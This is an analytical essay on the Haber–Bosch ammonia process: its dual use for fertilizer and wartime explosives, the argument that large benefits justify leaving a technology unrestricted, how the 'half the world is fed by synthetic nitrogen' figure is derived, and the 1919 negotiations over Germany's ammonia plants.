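# Nitrogen fertilizer and the argument that a technology's benefits are too large to restrict it

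## Ammonia as food and as munitions, and the argument from its benefits

Nitrogen fertilizer gives crops nitrogen in a form they can absorb. Most of it now starts as ammonia, a compound of nitrogen and hydrogen made by the Haber–Bosch process. The process combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen under high pressure, using a catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction). The world produces about 180 million tons of ammonia a year, and about 80 percent of it becomes fertilizer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*. By the usual estimate, roughly half the world's people depend on this fertilizer for their food.

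Ammonia is also the raw material for nitric acid, which armies need for explosives. The Haber–Bosch process is therefore a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and harmful or military uses. People now cite its history in arguments about other technologies, including advanced AI. They argue that if the world was right not to restrict ammonia synthesis because so many people depend on it for food, perhaps the world should not restrict other very beneficial technologies either.

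### Fixed nitrogen before 1913

Plants need nitrogen to build proteins. Air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, but plants can't use it because the two atoms in each nitrogen molecule are bound too tightly. They need fixed nitrogen, meaning nitrogen in a usable chemical form such as ammonia or nitrate. Bacteria do most of the fixing in nature, and some of them live in the roots of legumes such as beans and clover. Farmers traditionally kept fields productive by spreading manure or by growing a legume between other crops. But manure mostly returns nitrogen that animals took from the land, and a field can't produce wheat while it is planted with clover.

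In the nineteenth century Europe began to import fixed nitrogen. Bastias Saavedra (2014), in *Nitrate*, writes that Peru exported over 10 million tons of guano (bird droppings) between 1840 and 1870, until the best of it was gone. Buyers turned to saltpetre, or sodium nitrate, from the Atacama Desert. Chile took the nitrate regions from Peru and Bolivia in a war that ended in 1883, and in the 1890s it supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen the world used. In 1913 its share was still over half.

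The British chemist William Crookes warned of this dependence in 1898, in his presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He predicted that the world would run short of wheat once the Chilean deposits gave out, unless chemists learned to fix nitrogen from the air. Not everyone believed him. Travis (2015) recounts in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* that estimates of the remaining reserves ranged from two decades to more than a century, with the nitrate industry at the high end.

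The military side of the problem was also publicly known ten years before the first Haber–Bosch plant opened. In 1903 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wrote that "without saltpetre the best military is almost helpless", and that a power able to close Chile's few harbours could leave its enemy almost unable to fight.

Two industrial methods of fixing nitrogen came first. In Norway, Kristian Birkeland and Samuel Eyde blew air through a huge electric arc, which joined nitrogen to oxygen, and from 1907 their company sold the product as calcium nitrate. In Germany, Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro heated calcium carbide in nitrogen to make calcium cyanamide, which releases ammonia in damp soil. Both processes worked, but they used so much electricity that they made sense mainly near a waterfall or a cheap source of coal.

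### What Haber and Bosch added

Fritz Haber, a professor at Karlsruhe, combined nitrogen directly with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means the reaction is reversible, which made ammonia difficult to produce. The reaction barely proceeds at low temperatures, and at high temperatures it runs quickly but the ammonia also breaks back down into nitrogen and hydrogen. Haber and his British assistant Robert Le Rossignol got around this with a pressure of about 200 atmospheres, which favours ammonia because the reaction turns four volumes of gas into two. They added a catalyst, drew off the ammonia as it formed, and recycled the unreacted gas. In July 1909 they showed chemists from BASF, the leading German dye company, liquid ammonia coming out of an apparatus less than a metre high.

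Carl Bosch's team at BASF needed four more years to turn this into an industrial process. Haber's best catalyst was osmium, and the hundred grams or so that BASF bought were probably most of the world's supply. Alwin Mittasch ran over two thousand tests before he settled on specially treated iron. The steel reactors kept bursting because hydrogen seeped into the metal and made it brittle, so Bosch designed a double-walled reactor, with a soft inner wall that let the hydrogen through and an outer wall that withstood the pressure. Production began at Oppau, near Ludwigshafen, on 9 September 1913, at 20 tons of ammonia a day. The method's great advantage over the arc and cyanamide processes was that it did not need enormous amounts of electricity.

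At first this added very little to the supply of fertilizer. Travis reproduces a German newspaper's breakdown of the country's nitrogen use in 1913 (the percentages follow from its tonnages):

| Source | Tons of nitrogen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chilean nitrate | 116,000 | 52% |
| Ammonium sulphate from gasworks | 92,000 | 41% |
| Calcium cyanamide | 6,000 | 3% |
| Norwegian nitrate (electric arc) | 4,500 | 2% |
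| Haber–Bosch ammonia | 4,000 | 2% |

### From ammonia to fields or shells

A works that makes ammonia can turn it into fertilizer or explosives. Ammonia reacts with sulphuric acid to form ammonium sulphate, the fertilizer that Oppau first sold. It reacts with oxygen from the air to form nitric acid, which explosives makers need for compounds such as TNT. Nitric acid is also used to make fertilizer, so an inspector who found a nitric acid plant would still not know what it was for. The acid reacts with limestone to form the same calcium nitrate that Norwegian farmers bought, and with more ammonia to form ammonium nitrate, which both farms and munitions works use.

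Before the war Chilean nitrate remained the cheapest source of nitric acid, and the German arms industry had little reason to switch. But after the German advance failed at the Marne in September 1914, planners estimated that the army needed at least 12,000 tons of explosives a month. In December the Royal Navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, after which the British blockade closed the direct route from Chile. Germany had taken a third of Chile's nitrate exports in 1913 but, by Bastias Saavedra's figures, took none from 1915 to 1918.

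Bosch promised in October 1914 that an enlarged Oppau would supply the army by the following spring. The state provided a subsidy of six million marks, and BASF began making concentrated nitric acid from ammonia in May 1915. By the start of 1917, Oppau was making 250 tons of ammonia a day, or about 90,000 tons a year. A second, larger works, at Leuna in central Germany, shipped its first ammonia that April. In the last phase of the war, the two works together made 650 tons a day, 400 of them at Leuna. At that rate, they would make about 237,000 tons of ammonia in a year, containing about 195,000 tons of nitrogen. In 1913, Germany had consumed 222,500 tons of nitrogen from all sources.

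Most of this did not go to farms. Oppau stopped making ammonium sulphate in late 1914 and turned to munitions, and for the rest of the war German industry converted far more synthetic ammonia into nitric acid than into fertilizer. The government had expanded the cyanamide works partly for agriculture, and their output rose to nearly 600,000 tons a year, but Travis notes that much of it ended up in explosives. On the world market, the share of Chile's nitrate exports used for explosives rose from about a fifth before 1914 to almost four-fifths during the war.

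DPMA's *Carl Bosch*, a biographical page from the German patent office, gives BASF a much higher figure, over 500,000 tons of ammonia for munitions every year until 1918. This cannot be right if Travis's plant figures are even roughly correct. It is more than twice the annual rate at the end of the war and more than five times what Oppau could make before Leuna opened. Even a late proposal to expand Leuna to 240,000 tons a year would have brought the two plants' total to only 330,000. The number may be a garbled version of a post-war estimate that Germany could make 500,000 tons of nitrogen products a year in peacetime, with 60 percent coming from Haber–Bosch works and the rest from gasworks and cyanamide.

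The patent office's page also says that the German army would soon have been defenceless without BASF's ammonia. Many writers have made some version of this claim, but it is too strong for the early part of the war, because BASF made no concentrated acid from ammonia until May 1915. German munitions relied heavily on cyanamide for some time after that. Travis (2015) stresses in *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I* that Haber–Bosch was not the only important nitrogen process in wartime Germany, "despite much belief to the contrary". Bastias Saavedra relays a more careful claim, plausible but impossible to test, that Germany would have lost by 1915 without synthetic nitrogen of any kind.

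The war also greatly helped the fertilizer industry. Travis thinks wartime needs secured the future of synthetic ammonia, which might otherwise have stayed one novel process among many. BASF had planned before the war to expand Oppau for fertilizer, so some growth would have come anyway. But the state, because it wanted shells, paid for much of the capacity that farmers later relied on.

Other governments drew the same lesson. *The Nitrogen Industry* (1922), a British book, complains that Britain was the only great power still without synthetic nitrogen works "for the purposes of peace and war", and urges the country to build some. During the Second World War, the US government built ten ammonia plants for munitions, and CropWatch's *Fertilizer History P3* puts their output at 730,000 tons a year by the end of the war. This affects what the ammonia case can prove, because food was only one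 reason to leave the process unrestricted, and another was that the governments able to restrict it wanted the explosives.

### The benefit argument

The benefit argument is the claim that a technology's civilian benefits are so large that its core should not face restrictions. The core technology is the general capability from which both the civilian and the harmful uses come: ammonia synthesis here, uranium enrichment or a general-purpose AI model in other cases. Bosch used a version of the argument at Versailles in 1919, in defence of Germany's plants. In full it goes like this:

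1. The technology's civilian benefit is huge.
2. Restricting the core technology would forfeit that benefit.
3. The harm is smaller than the benefit, or governments can deal with it downstream.
4. Therefore governments should leave the core technology free.

For ammonia today, hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. The argument most easily goes wrong in the second, which confuses the total benefit, everything people would lose if the technology vanished, with the marginal benefit, what they would lose under a particular restriction after adjusting to it. A ban on Haber–Bosch in Germany in the autumn of 1913 would have removed under 2 percent of the country's nitrogen, and Germany could have bought the difference from Chile. The same ban in 1918, during the blockade, would have removed the country's largest source. A rule that made every ammonia works register and report its sales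 might cost farmers almost nothing in either year. The claim that "half the world eats from this" is about the total benefit, so it does not settle how much people would lose under any of these three measures.

The third premise makes two alternative claims, which need different evidence. The claim that the harm is smaller requires some way to weigh food against deaths. The claim that governments can handle the harm downstream requires end-use controls that work, meaning rules on particular products, purposes or users that leave the core technology unrestricted. Wartime Germany is a difficult case for the second claim because the user was the state itself, which was unlikely to enforce a rule against its own army.

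Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because it assumes that a government must either leave a technology unrestricted or give it up. A government can also license the technology, inspect it, cap it or limit who may own it.

### Five questions for each case

Whether the argument holds depends on facts that vary a lot between technologies and decades. Five questions cover most of these facts.

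1. **How much benefit would this restriction remove?** The answer has to concern the actual measure on the table and its marginal cost.

2. **Does a replacement exist?** Germany in 1914 had cyanamide and gasworks ammonia, and before the blockade it had Chile. Replacements can be slow or expensive and still change the answer. They can also serve the harmful use as well as the civilian one, as cyanamide did.

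3. **Can a rule separate the harmful use from the civilian one?** Call this separability: how far governments can block the harm without losing the benefit. For ammonia it is poor near the start of the chain, where fertilizer and munitions share the same plants and even the same nitric acid. It improves further along, since nobody spreads TNT on a field.

4. **How large is the harm, and how reversible?** The shells of the First World War killed on a vast scale, and no one can undo that. Still, a government that regretted its policy on ammonia would have had the chance to change it afterwards. For a technology whose worst case leaves no such chance, a benefit of the same size would justify less.

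5. **Was the benefit already real when governments decided, or only a forecast?** In 1913 the case for ammonia rested on Crookes's prediction and on 4,000 tons of nitrogen. Billions of people came to depend on the process later. They count in favour of the decision in hindsight, but nobody at the time could have pointed to them.

The answer to each question depends on whether a restriction denies one country access or applies to the technology everywhere. The British blockade kept Chilean nitrate from Germany while the Allies went on buying it, and Chile's exports in 1916 rose above their pre-war level, to almost 3 million tons. The world lost little nitrogen, and the loss fell on one population. Under a worldwide restriction, no country could make up a shortage by importing, but none would gain an advantage over a rival that had complied. The number of people who live on synthetic nitrogen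 is therefore a poor measure of the harm from closing the plants in a single country, which may be able to buy finished fertilizer from its neighbours.

Denying one country access has its own weakness, because it gives that country a strong reason to find a substitute. Germany was Chile's largest nitrate customer until 1914. Four years of blockade pushed it to build the world's largest synthetic ammonia industry, which its enemies tried to copy in the years after the war.

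## How many people synthetic nitrogen feeds, and how the figure is calculated

The estimate that synthetic nitrogen feeds half the world comes mostly from two sources. Vaclav Smil of the University of Manitoba calculated around 2000 that about 40 percent of people depended on it. In 2008 the nitrogen researcher Jan Willem Erisman and four colleagues put the figure at 48 percent. Nobody can count these people directly, because almost everyone eats some food grown with fertilizer and some grown without it. Smil traced the nitrogen in food to its origin, while Erisman's group estimated how many people farms could have fed without the Haber–Bosch process.

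### Smil's 40 percent

Smil (1999), in *Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture*, started from a nitrogen budget for the world's farmland in the mid-1990s. Synthetic fertilizer supplied 44 to 51 percent of the nitrogen in crops. Cropland supplied about 85 percent of the nitrogen in people's food protein, directly or through farm animals, and pastures and fish supplied the rest. Multiplying the two shares gives 37 to 43 percent, so synthetic fertilizer supplied the nitrogen for roughly 40 percent of the world's dietary protein.

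The multiplication treats all nitrogen on a field alike, but fields lose less of the nitrogen that bacteria fix or that organic matter holds than of fertilizer nitrogen. Fertilizer's true share may therefore be a little lower. On the other hand, the budget counts all the nitrogen in manure as manure, although some of it came from fertilizer by way of animal feed.

The figure so far is a share of protein, but Smil also made a separate argument about the number of people fed. Rich countries used about a third of the world's nitrogen fertilizer, much of it for meat, dairy and exports, and he thought they could use half as much and still eat adequately. In poor countries, fertilizer supplied about 55 percent of the nitrogen reaching fields, and fields supplied 92 percent of the protein, so about half of all protein there came from Haber–Bosch ammonia. That was enough for 2.2 billion people, again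 close to 40 percent of the world's population. The match is a coincidence, since the first result describes the average diet and the second describes people in poor countries who had little food to spare.

As a check, Smil calculated how many people the farming methods of 1900 could feed on the cropland of the late 1990s. In 1900, farmers supported 1.625 billion people on 850 million hectares with almost no mineral fertilizer. The same yields on 1.5 billion hectares would feed about 2.9 billion, or 3.2 billion with grazing and fishing. The 3.2 billion would be 53 percent of the 6 billion people alive in the late 1990s, and they would have to eat the sparse, mostly vegetarian diets of 1900. On the average diet of the 1990s, the same farms would feed only 2.4 billion.

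Smil (2002), in *Nitrogen and food production*, repeats these results next to the conclusion that 40 percent of humanity owes its survival to the process. The numbers are easy to mix up because 40 percent in the last calculation is the share of people who could eat *without* synthetic nitrogen, which leaves 60 percent who could not. His methods therefore give 40, 47 or 60 percent, depending on the question and the diet. The two higher figures are probably too high, because they assume that seeds, irrigation and pest control would not have improved during a century without the process.

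### Erisman's 48 percent

In *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, Erisman, Sutton, Galloway and colleagues (2008) assumed that without additional nitrogen, other improvements would have raised farm productivity by 20 percent between 1950 and 2000. On this basis they estimated that nitrogen fertilizer fed 44 percent of the world's people in 2000 and 48 percent in 2008.

They print no formula, but a simple one nearly reproduces the later figure. By their estimate, a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. Raise 1.9 by 20 percent and the hectare supports 2.28 people, or 53 percent of the actual number. The other 47 percent depend on synthetic nitrogen. The same formula shows how much rides on the 20 percent:

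| Assumed improvement without extra nitrogen | Share of people dependent in 2008 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 60% | 29% |

Erisman and colleagues cite no source for their choice of 20 percent. A low number is reasonable because the best-known improvements of the period needed nitrogen to work. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug, whom Smil quotes, called the new wheat and rice varieties the catalysts of the Green Revolution and fertilizer its fuel. But 20 percent over fifty years is less than 0.4 percent a year, and farmers and breeders short of nitrogen would have had strong reasons to develop crops that used it sparingly, plant more legumes and waste less. Nobody can observe what they would have achieved, and a true figure ten points lower would not be very surprising.

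People sometimes quote two other percentages from the paper instead of the 48 percent. Erisman and colleagues estimate that nitrogen fertilizer supported about 27 percent of the world's population over the century, and that this amounts to around 4 billion births, or 42 percent of all births since 1908.

### How 48 percent became "half the world"

Most people now encounter the figure through Our World in Data, a research website based in Oxford. Its *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) brings together the estimates of Smil and Erisman, which mostly fall between 40 and 50 percent, and concludes that around half the world's people probably depend on synthetic nitrogen.

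The site's staff estimated the historical values in the chart behind the article from a graph in Erisman's paper. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *World Population (without Haber-Bosch nitrogen)* (2026), they then extended the line to 2015 by assuming that synthetic nitrogen fed about 50 percent of the world's population, give or take two points. In July 2026 they replaced this series with a more cautious one, Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026), which holds the share at 48 percent for every year after 2008. Any increase since then in the number of people fed by synthetic nitrogen comes from population growth alone.

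Other articles draw on these pages and are not independent estimates. Future Farming's *fertiliser feeds half of the worlds population* cites the 2017 article for its headline figure. Sustainability by Numbers' *Is the world approaching 'peak fertilizer'?* simply states that around half of humanity relies on synthetic fertilizer.

Lorenzo Rosa and Paolo Gabrielli provide the closest thing to an independent check, calculating that synthetic nitrogen fed 3.8 billion people in 2019. As they explain in Rural 21's *Producing nitrogen fertiliser with net-zero CO₂ emissions*, they worked country by country from fertilizer use, losses in the field, losses between farm and fork, and the protein in people's diets. This method does not require Erisman's 20 percent figure. Carnegie Science, where Rosa works, repeats the 3.8 billion figure in *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase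 food security*. Our World in Data cites the study to support keeping its own estimate at 48 percent.

### Protein, food and people

People who cite this figure often conflate three claims. The best supported is that nearly half the nitrogen in the protein people eat came from synthetic ammonia. Researchers can calculate this from farm statistics without estimating what would have happened if synthetic fertilizer had never existed.

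The claim that half the world's *food* depends on synthetic nitrogen goes further than the claim about protein, because some foods supply many calories but little protein. *Food balance sheets*, a statistical brief from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, shows that vegetable oils, oil crops and sugar provided 21 percent of the world's calories in 2023 but only 4 percent of its protein. Some of these calories take little nitrogen to produce. Smil mentions varieties of sugar cane that live with nitrogen-fixing bacteria and grow well without any fertilizer. So losing half the world's protein, though disastrous, would not necessarily mean losing half its calories.

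Fertilizer's share of the increase in crop yields is also easily confused with its share of the whole harvest. Erisman and colleagues cite an estimate that nitrogen fertilizer caused 30 to 50 percent of the increase. If yields tripled and fertilizer caused 40 percent of the rise, it would account for about 27 percent of the present harvest.

The claim about people needs the most assumptions, including what farmers would have done instead, what everyone would eat, and who would go without. It also depends on whether the Haber-Bosch process never existed or disappears tomorrow. Our World in Data writes of several billion people who would have died early or never been born. If the process had never existed, most of them would never have been born, because the population would have grown more slowly. If it vanished next year, the same number of people would already be alive and would go hungry.

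Crediting all this to Haber and Bosch overstates their contribution. Without their process, the arc and cyanamide methods would still have produced some synthetic nitrogen, though less of it and at a higher cost.

### A nitrogen balance for the last decade

Current figures can be used to trace nitrogen from fertilizer to food. FAO's *Cropland nutrient balance* covers the part up to harvest. In the ten years to 2023, farmers applied an average of 102 million tons of nitrogen a year as mineral fertilizer, almost all of it synthetic. This was 56 percent of the nitrogen that reached cropland. The rest came from manure, biological fixation, deposition from the air and, in small amounts, seed. Harvested crops removed 99 million tons a year.

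Smil's account of the mid-1990s is still the best complete one for the second half. Of 60 million tons of nitrogen in harvested crops, about 21 million (35 percent) reached consumers in plant foods or in meat, milk and eggs from crop-fed animals. Households then wasted about a tenth.

| Step | Calculation | Million tons of nitrogen a year |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fertilizer on cropland | FAO | 102 |
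| All nitrogen reaching cropland | 102 ÷ 0.56 | 182 |
| Nitrogen in harvested crops | FAO | 99 |
| Crop nitrogen reaching consumers | 99 × 0.35 | 35 |
| Crop nitrogen eaten | 35 × 0.9 | 31 |
| Part of this that came from fertilizer | 31 × 0.56 | 17.5 |

Only about 17 of every 100 tons of fertilizer nitrogen end up in someone's mouth. Rosa and Gabrielli put it at roughly 20.

The number of people fed can be estimated by dividing the 17.5 million tons of nitrogen by the amount one person eats. The median intake is 84 grams of protein a day, according to Rosa and Gabrielli, and protein is about 16 percent nitrogen, so a person eats about 4.9 kilograms of nitrogen a year. At that rate, the nitrogen would feed 3.6 billion people. Multiplying fertilizer's 56 percent share of cropland nitrogen by the 85 percent of protein that comes from cropland gives a second estimate of 48 percent, or 3.8 billion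 out of 8 billion people. The two estimates differ slightly because the data come from different decades and sources.

The number of people is much less stable than it looks. Here is what happens to the 3.6 billion when one assumption changes and the amount of fertilizer stays at 102 million tons:

| Change | People fed by the fertilizer |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 billion |
| Everyone eats 50 g of protein a day, about the recommended amount | 6.0 billion |
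| Everyone gets 100 g, the rich-country average of the 1990s | 3.0 billion |
| People eat a third of the crops now fed to animals | 4.6 billion |
| Losses between farm and fork fall by half, from 42% to 21% | 4.9 billion |
| Crops take up 41% of the nitrogen on fields, as in the 1980s, and not 54% | 2.7 billion |
| Crops take up 68%, as in the Americas in 2023 | 4.5 billion |

The feed row uses Smil's conversion rates. Animals need nearly 7 kilograms of nitrogen in feed to produce 1 kilogram of nitrogen in meat, eggs and milk. When people eat food crops directly, about 70 percent of the nitrogen in the crops reaches them. The row's estimate is optimistic because people can't eat some feed, such as bran and oilseed cake.

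Throughout the table, fertilizer's share of the world's protein stays close to 48 percent, because waste and diet affect nitrogen from a factory and nitrogen from a clover field in much the same way. Better efficiency also raises the number of people the fertilizer is counted as feeding, though in practice it would let farmers buy less fertilizer. If crops everywhere took up 68 percent of the nitrogen on their fields, farmers could grow today's harvest with 146 million tons of nitrogen in total. They could then cut synthetic fertilizer by more than a third, from 102 million tons to about 66 million.

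Most of the world probably can't reach that target. The Americas score well partly because they grow so many soybeans, which fix their own nitrogen. Still, a third of the fertilizer is a lot to be able to do without, even in theory, when half the world supposedly depends on it for food.

### Why a 10 percent cut does not take food from 10 percent

The gap exists because crops respond less and less to each additional kilogram of nitrogen. The first few kilograms relieve a severe shortage. Later ones help less, and eventually water, sunlight or another nutrient limits the crop and the extra nitrogen washes away. Agronomists often describe this with a quadratic curve. An illustrative one for a cereal, with Y as tons of grain per hectare and N as kilograms of fertilizer nitrogen per hectare, is:

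Y = 4 + 0.048N − 0.00012N²

A field with no fertilizer yields 4 tons, and the yield peaks at 8.8 tons with 200 kilograms of nitrogen. Now suppose three farmers each use 10 percent less:

| Nitrogen before the cut (kg/ha) | Yield before the cut (t/ha) | Yield lost | Grain lost per kg of nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9 | 1.8% | 43 kg |
| 150 | 8.5 | 2.4% | 14 kg |
| 200 | 8.8 | 0.5% | 2 kg |

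Without fertilizer, the yield of the farmer using 150 kilograms would fall from 8.5 tons to 4, so the total benefit of the fertilizer is more than half the crop. On this curve, using 10 percent less fertilizer would reduce the harvest by 2.4 percent, and using half as much would reduce it by 19 percent. If every kilogram added the same amount to the yield, the 10 percent cut would reduce the harvest by 5.3 percent.

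The last column matters more for policy. Taking a kilogram of nitrogen from the first farmer reduces the grain harvest by about eighteen times as much as taking one from the third. Ritchie, Roser and Rosado (2022) make the same point about countries in *Fertilizers*: some need more fertilizer to raise their yields, while others could use less without producing less food. By FAO's figures, Asia's fields received 95 kilograms more nitrogen per hectare than crops removed in 2023, and Africa's only 13. A 10 percent cut in world fertilizer use would be about 10 million tons, less than a fifth of Asia's surplus of about 54 million tons.

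However, a real restriction might not fall on places where nitrogen is abundant. If it raised the price, the farmers who gave up fertilizer would tend to be the poorest, and many of them farm where additional fertilizer raises yields the most. Trade restrictions could be worse, since Rosa and Gabrielli estimate that 1.07 billion people eat food that depends on imported fertilizer and another 710 million eat food that depends on fertilizer made with imported natural gas. The same number of tons can therefore have a marginal benefit far below the average in one place and above it in another.

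The effect of a cut in fertilizer also depends on how long it lasts and how long farmers have to adapt. Crops can draw on nitrogen left in the soil for a season or two, so a lasting cut would eventually do more damage than a short one. Given years to adapt, farmers can change their rotations and use manure better, but Sri Lanka's farmers did not have that time when their government banned synthetic fertilizer in 2021.

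### Feeding the world without synthetic nitrogen

A complete ban would also remove the first units of nitrogen fertilizer, which raise yields the most, and the modeled results are much worse than for a partial cut. Smil calculated that if food were shared perfectly and everyone accepted a frugal but adequate diet, the harvest could be about 10 percent smaller, but ammonia synthesis would still have to supply at least a third of the nitrogen in it.

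Muller, Schader, El-Hage Scialabba and colleagues (2017), in *Strategies for feeding the world more sustainably with organic agriculture*, modelled whether organic farming, which forbids synthetic nitrogen, could feed the world in 2050. They found that full conversion on its own would require 16 to 33 percent more farmland than the conventional forecast. If people also wasted less food and stopped growing animal feed on land that could grow food for people, no extra land would be needed, but supplying enough nitrogen would still be difficult.

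*Global option space for organic agriculture is delimited by nitrogen availability* (Barbieri, Pellerin, Seufert and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much food organic farming could produce worldwide, given limits on nitrogen supply. Earlier studies had often applied yields from existing organic farms to the whole world, but many of those farms use manure from animals whose feed was grown with synthetic nitrogen, a source that would disappear if every farm converted. With nitrogen limits in the model, a fully organic world produced 36 percent less food than a conventional one. Organic farming on 40 to 60 percent of farmland remained feasible, provided that governments reorganized livestock farming and people ate fewer calories.

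These results can depend heavily on assumptions about diet and management, as Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui (2023) report in *Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity depends on diets, land use and nitrogen management*. In models that assume little meat, little waste and careful recycling, farms can feed a very large population with little or no synthetic nitrogen. Smil thought the chances of any government bringing about such a world were "extremely slim".

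Legumes are the obvious replacement, since they fix nitrogen without a factory. Our World in Data doubts that they could ever have replaced Haber–Bosch, because in late nineteenth-century western Europe they typically yielded less than half as much as cereals, and because people tend to eat fewer beans as they get richer. This underrates soybeans, which have a huge market as animal feed. In the Americas, biological fixation now supplies slightly more nitrogen than mineral fertilizer, 22 million tons a year against 21 million. But soybeans leave little nitrogen for the next crop. Smil notes that high-yielding American soybeans can take up to 80 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare out of the soil.

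Together, the models support the claim that removing all synthetic nitrogen would cause a catastrophic shortage with today's diets. With decades of preparation and very different diets, the shortage might be much smaller, and a partial reduction might cause none. This is a narrower claim than "half the world would starve".

### What pollution takes off the benefit

Crops don't absorb all the nitrogen they receive, and FAO puts the world's surplus at 85 million tons in 2023. Some of it turns back into harmless nitrogen gas, but much of the rest pollutes water and air, feeds algal blooms and crowds out plants adapted to poor soils. GRID-Arendal's *Production of nitrogen fertilizer in relation to world population* estimates that people have increased the amount of new reactive nitrogen entering the environment each year by about 150 percent since pre-industrial times. Rosa and Gabrielli attribute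 about 2 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to synthetic nitrogen, mostly through nitrous oxide from soils.

Higher yields offset part of this harm by reducing the land needed for crops. At the yields and diets of 1900, 6 billion people would need about 3.1 billion hectares of cropland, twice what the world farmed in the late 1990s. No one has converted the pollution into a number of people to subtract from the 48 percent. But the last kilograms of fertilizer on a heavily fertilized field add the least grain and the most pollution, so some restrictions could do more good than harm.

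### The share in earlier years

Governments made their decisions about ammonia when far fewer people depended on it, but the published series gives little information about those years. Our World in Data's older version had no values between 1910 and 1930 or between 1940 and 1950. The new version also draws straight lines between its data points, so the chart's figures for years such as 1920 or 1946 may only be interpolations.

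Rough values are possible with Smil's method, which takes fertilizer's share of crop nitrogen and multiplies it by 85 percent:

| Year | Share of people supported | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 1920 | Under 1% | Full output of Oppau and Leuna at the end of the war |
| 1946 | Perhaps 5–8% | Slightly below the estimate for 1950 |
| 1960 | Roughly 15–20% | Growth between 1950 and the mid-1960s |
| 2000 | 40–44% | Smil; Erisman and colleagues |
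| Now | About 48% | FAO balance; Our World in Data |

In 1920, the two German works could make about 195,000 tons of nitrogen a year, nearly all of the world's Haber–Bosch capacity. Smil estimates that the world's harvest contained 11 million tons of nitrogen in 1900. Crops absorb about half of the nitrogen farmers apply, so even if every ton the works could make had gone to farms, it would have supplied less than 1 percent of the nitrogen in a harvest of that size.

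Smil's lecture implies that the world used about 3.7 million tons of fertilizer nitrogen in 1950, since use had grown 23-fold by the late 1990s. FAO's figures for the 1960s imply that other sources added about 38 million tons to cropland. If they added about as much in 1950, fertilizer supported roughly 8 percent of people, and the share in 1946 was probably lower. Some of the fertilizer nitrogen still came from Chile and from coke ovens. By 1960 fertilizer use had reached perhaps 10 million tons. These estimates could easily be off by several percentage points, but the order of magnitude is reliable. According to Rural Voice's *Global Fertilizer Use Rebounds but Prices Remain Volatile, FAO Warns*, the world used a record 115 million tons in 2024, about thirty times the 1950 amount.

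A worldwide share can also hide how much one country has at stake. The same 195,000 tons equalled almost nine-tenths of Germany's nitrogen consumption in 1913.

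## 1919: the famine argument for keeping Germany's ammonia plants

After the armistice of November 1918, the Allies had to decide what to do with the ammonia plants at Oppau and Leuna. France wanted them destroyed as munitions works. Carl Bosch, who represented the German chemical industry in the peace negotiations, replied that people would starve without their fertilizer. The plants survived, and popular accounts usually credit his argument. But their survival also gave France the know-how to build its own ammonia industry, which probably mattered more.

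### The French demand

According to *La refondation de l'industrie chimique française de l'azote au lendemain du Traité* (Gannon, 2021), France called for the destruction of all German armaments factories before the peace negotiations. French negotiators counted the nitrogen and dye works among them. The treaty signed at Versailles on 28 June 1919 ordered Germany to close every establishment that made arms, munitions or "any war material whatever", apart from those the Allies approved. That clause did not mention ammonia. The treaty did explicitly forbid Germany to make or import poison gas, in a clause quoted on the online history page *Disarmament*. The fate of the ammonia works at Oppau and Leuna therefore depended on whether they counted as munitions factories.

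Allied officials had already faced this question early in 1919, when French inspectors asked to see the Oppau plant in the occupied Rhineland running. Bosch refused to start it. The inter-Allied authorities backed him, saying that ammonia synthesis was a commercial process and outside the military inspectors' authority. The plants' civilian use was therefore protecting them several months before France and BASF reached an agreement.

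### What Bosch argued

The evidence that Bosch relied mainly on the threat of famine at Versailles is weaker than some accounts suggest. DPMA calls it his main argument, and heise online says much the same. But Maria Altrichter, in a biography of Bosch written for the city of Linz, notes that he preferred to give instructions orally and left few written records. Besides famine, he warned that the Allies needed a strong Germany as a barrier against Russian communism, and he wrote a paper for the German delegation on the return of confiscated property and patents.

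The famine argument appears most clearly in accounts of a later meeting in Paris with Georges Patart, the head of the Service des poudres, France's state explosives agency. Patart insisted that the plants had to go because of their military value. Bosch answered that regions damaged by the war faced famine and badly needed the fertilizer. Patart accepted this claim and used it to ask for the technology, saying that if the plants were so vital to agriculture, France should have them too.

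DPMA adds that Fritz Haber's Nobel Prize strengthened Bosch's case, because the Swedish academy had stressed the importance of nitrogen fertilizer for food. The prize cannot have affected the treaty, because the academy did not award it until November 1919, more than four months after the signing, although it was nominally for 1918. It can hardly have influenced Bosch's agreement with Patart either, which they concluded on 11 November. Bosch could have mentioned the prize at the Spa conference in 1920, where he again appeared as an expert, but it would have been unlikely to win over the French. Haber had directed Germany's gas warfare, and two French laureates announced that they would refuse their own prizes as long as he received his.

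### What France received

The bargain began in June 1919, when Bosch climbed the wall of the park at Versailles at night to meet secretly with a French chemist named Frossard. Frossard put him in touch with Patart, who took over the explosives agency on 23 July. Gannon, a great-grandson of Patart who had access to the family's papers, identifies the chemist as Louis Frossard, a member of the commission that supervised German chemical plants. Other accounts name Louis's brother Joseph.

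It is often said that France got the right to use the ammonia patent. France had that right already, because Article 297 of the treaty gave the Allies access to German patents. It lacked the practical knowledge needed to make the patents work, and its missions to BASF's plants had failed to get it. Under the agreement of 11 November, BASF promised to reveal its methods and to send chemists and engineers to help build plants in France, and Germany kept its own works. The French state promised in return:

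- a fixed sum of 5 million francs, in two payments;
- a royalty on every kilogram of nitrogen in the ammonia it produced, starting when output reached 30 tons of nitrogen a day and running for 15 years.

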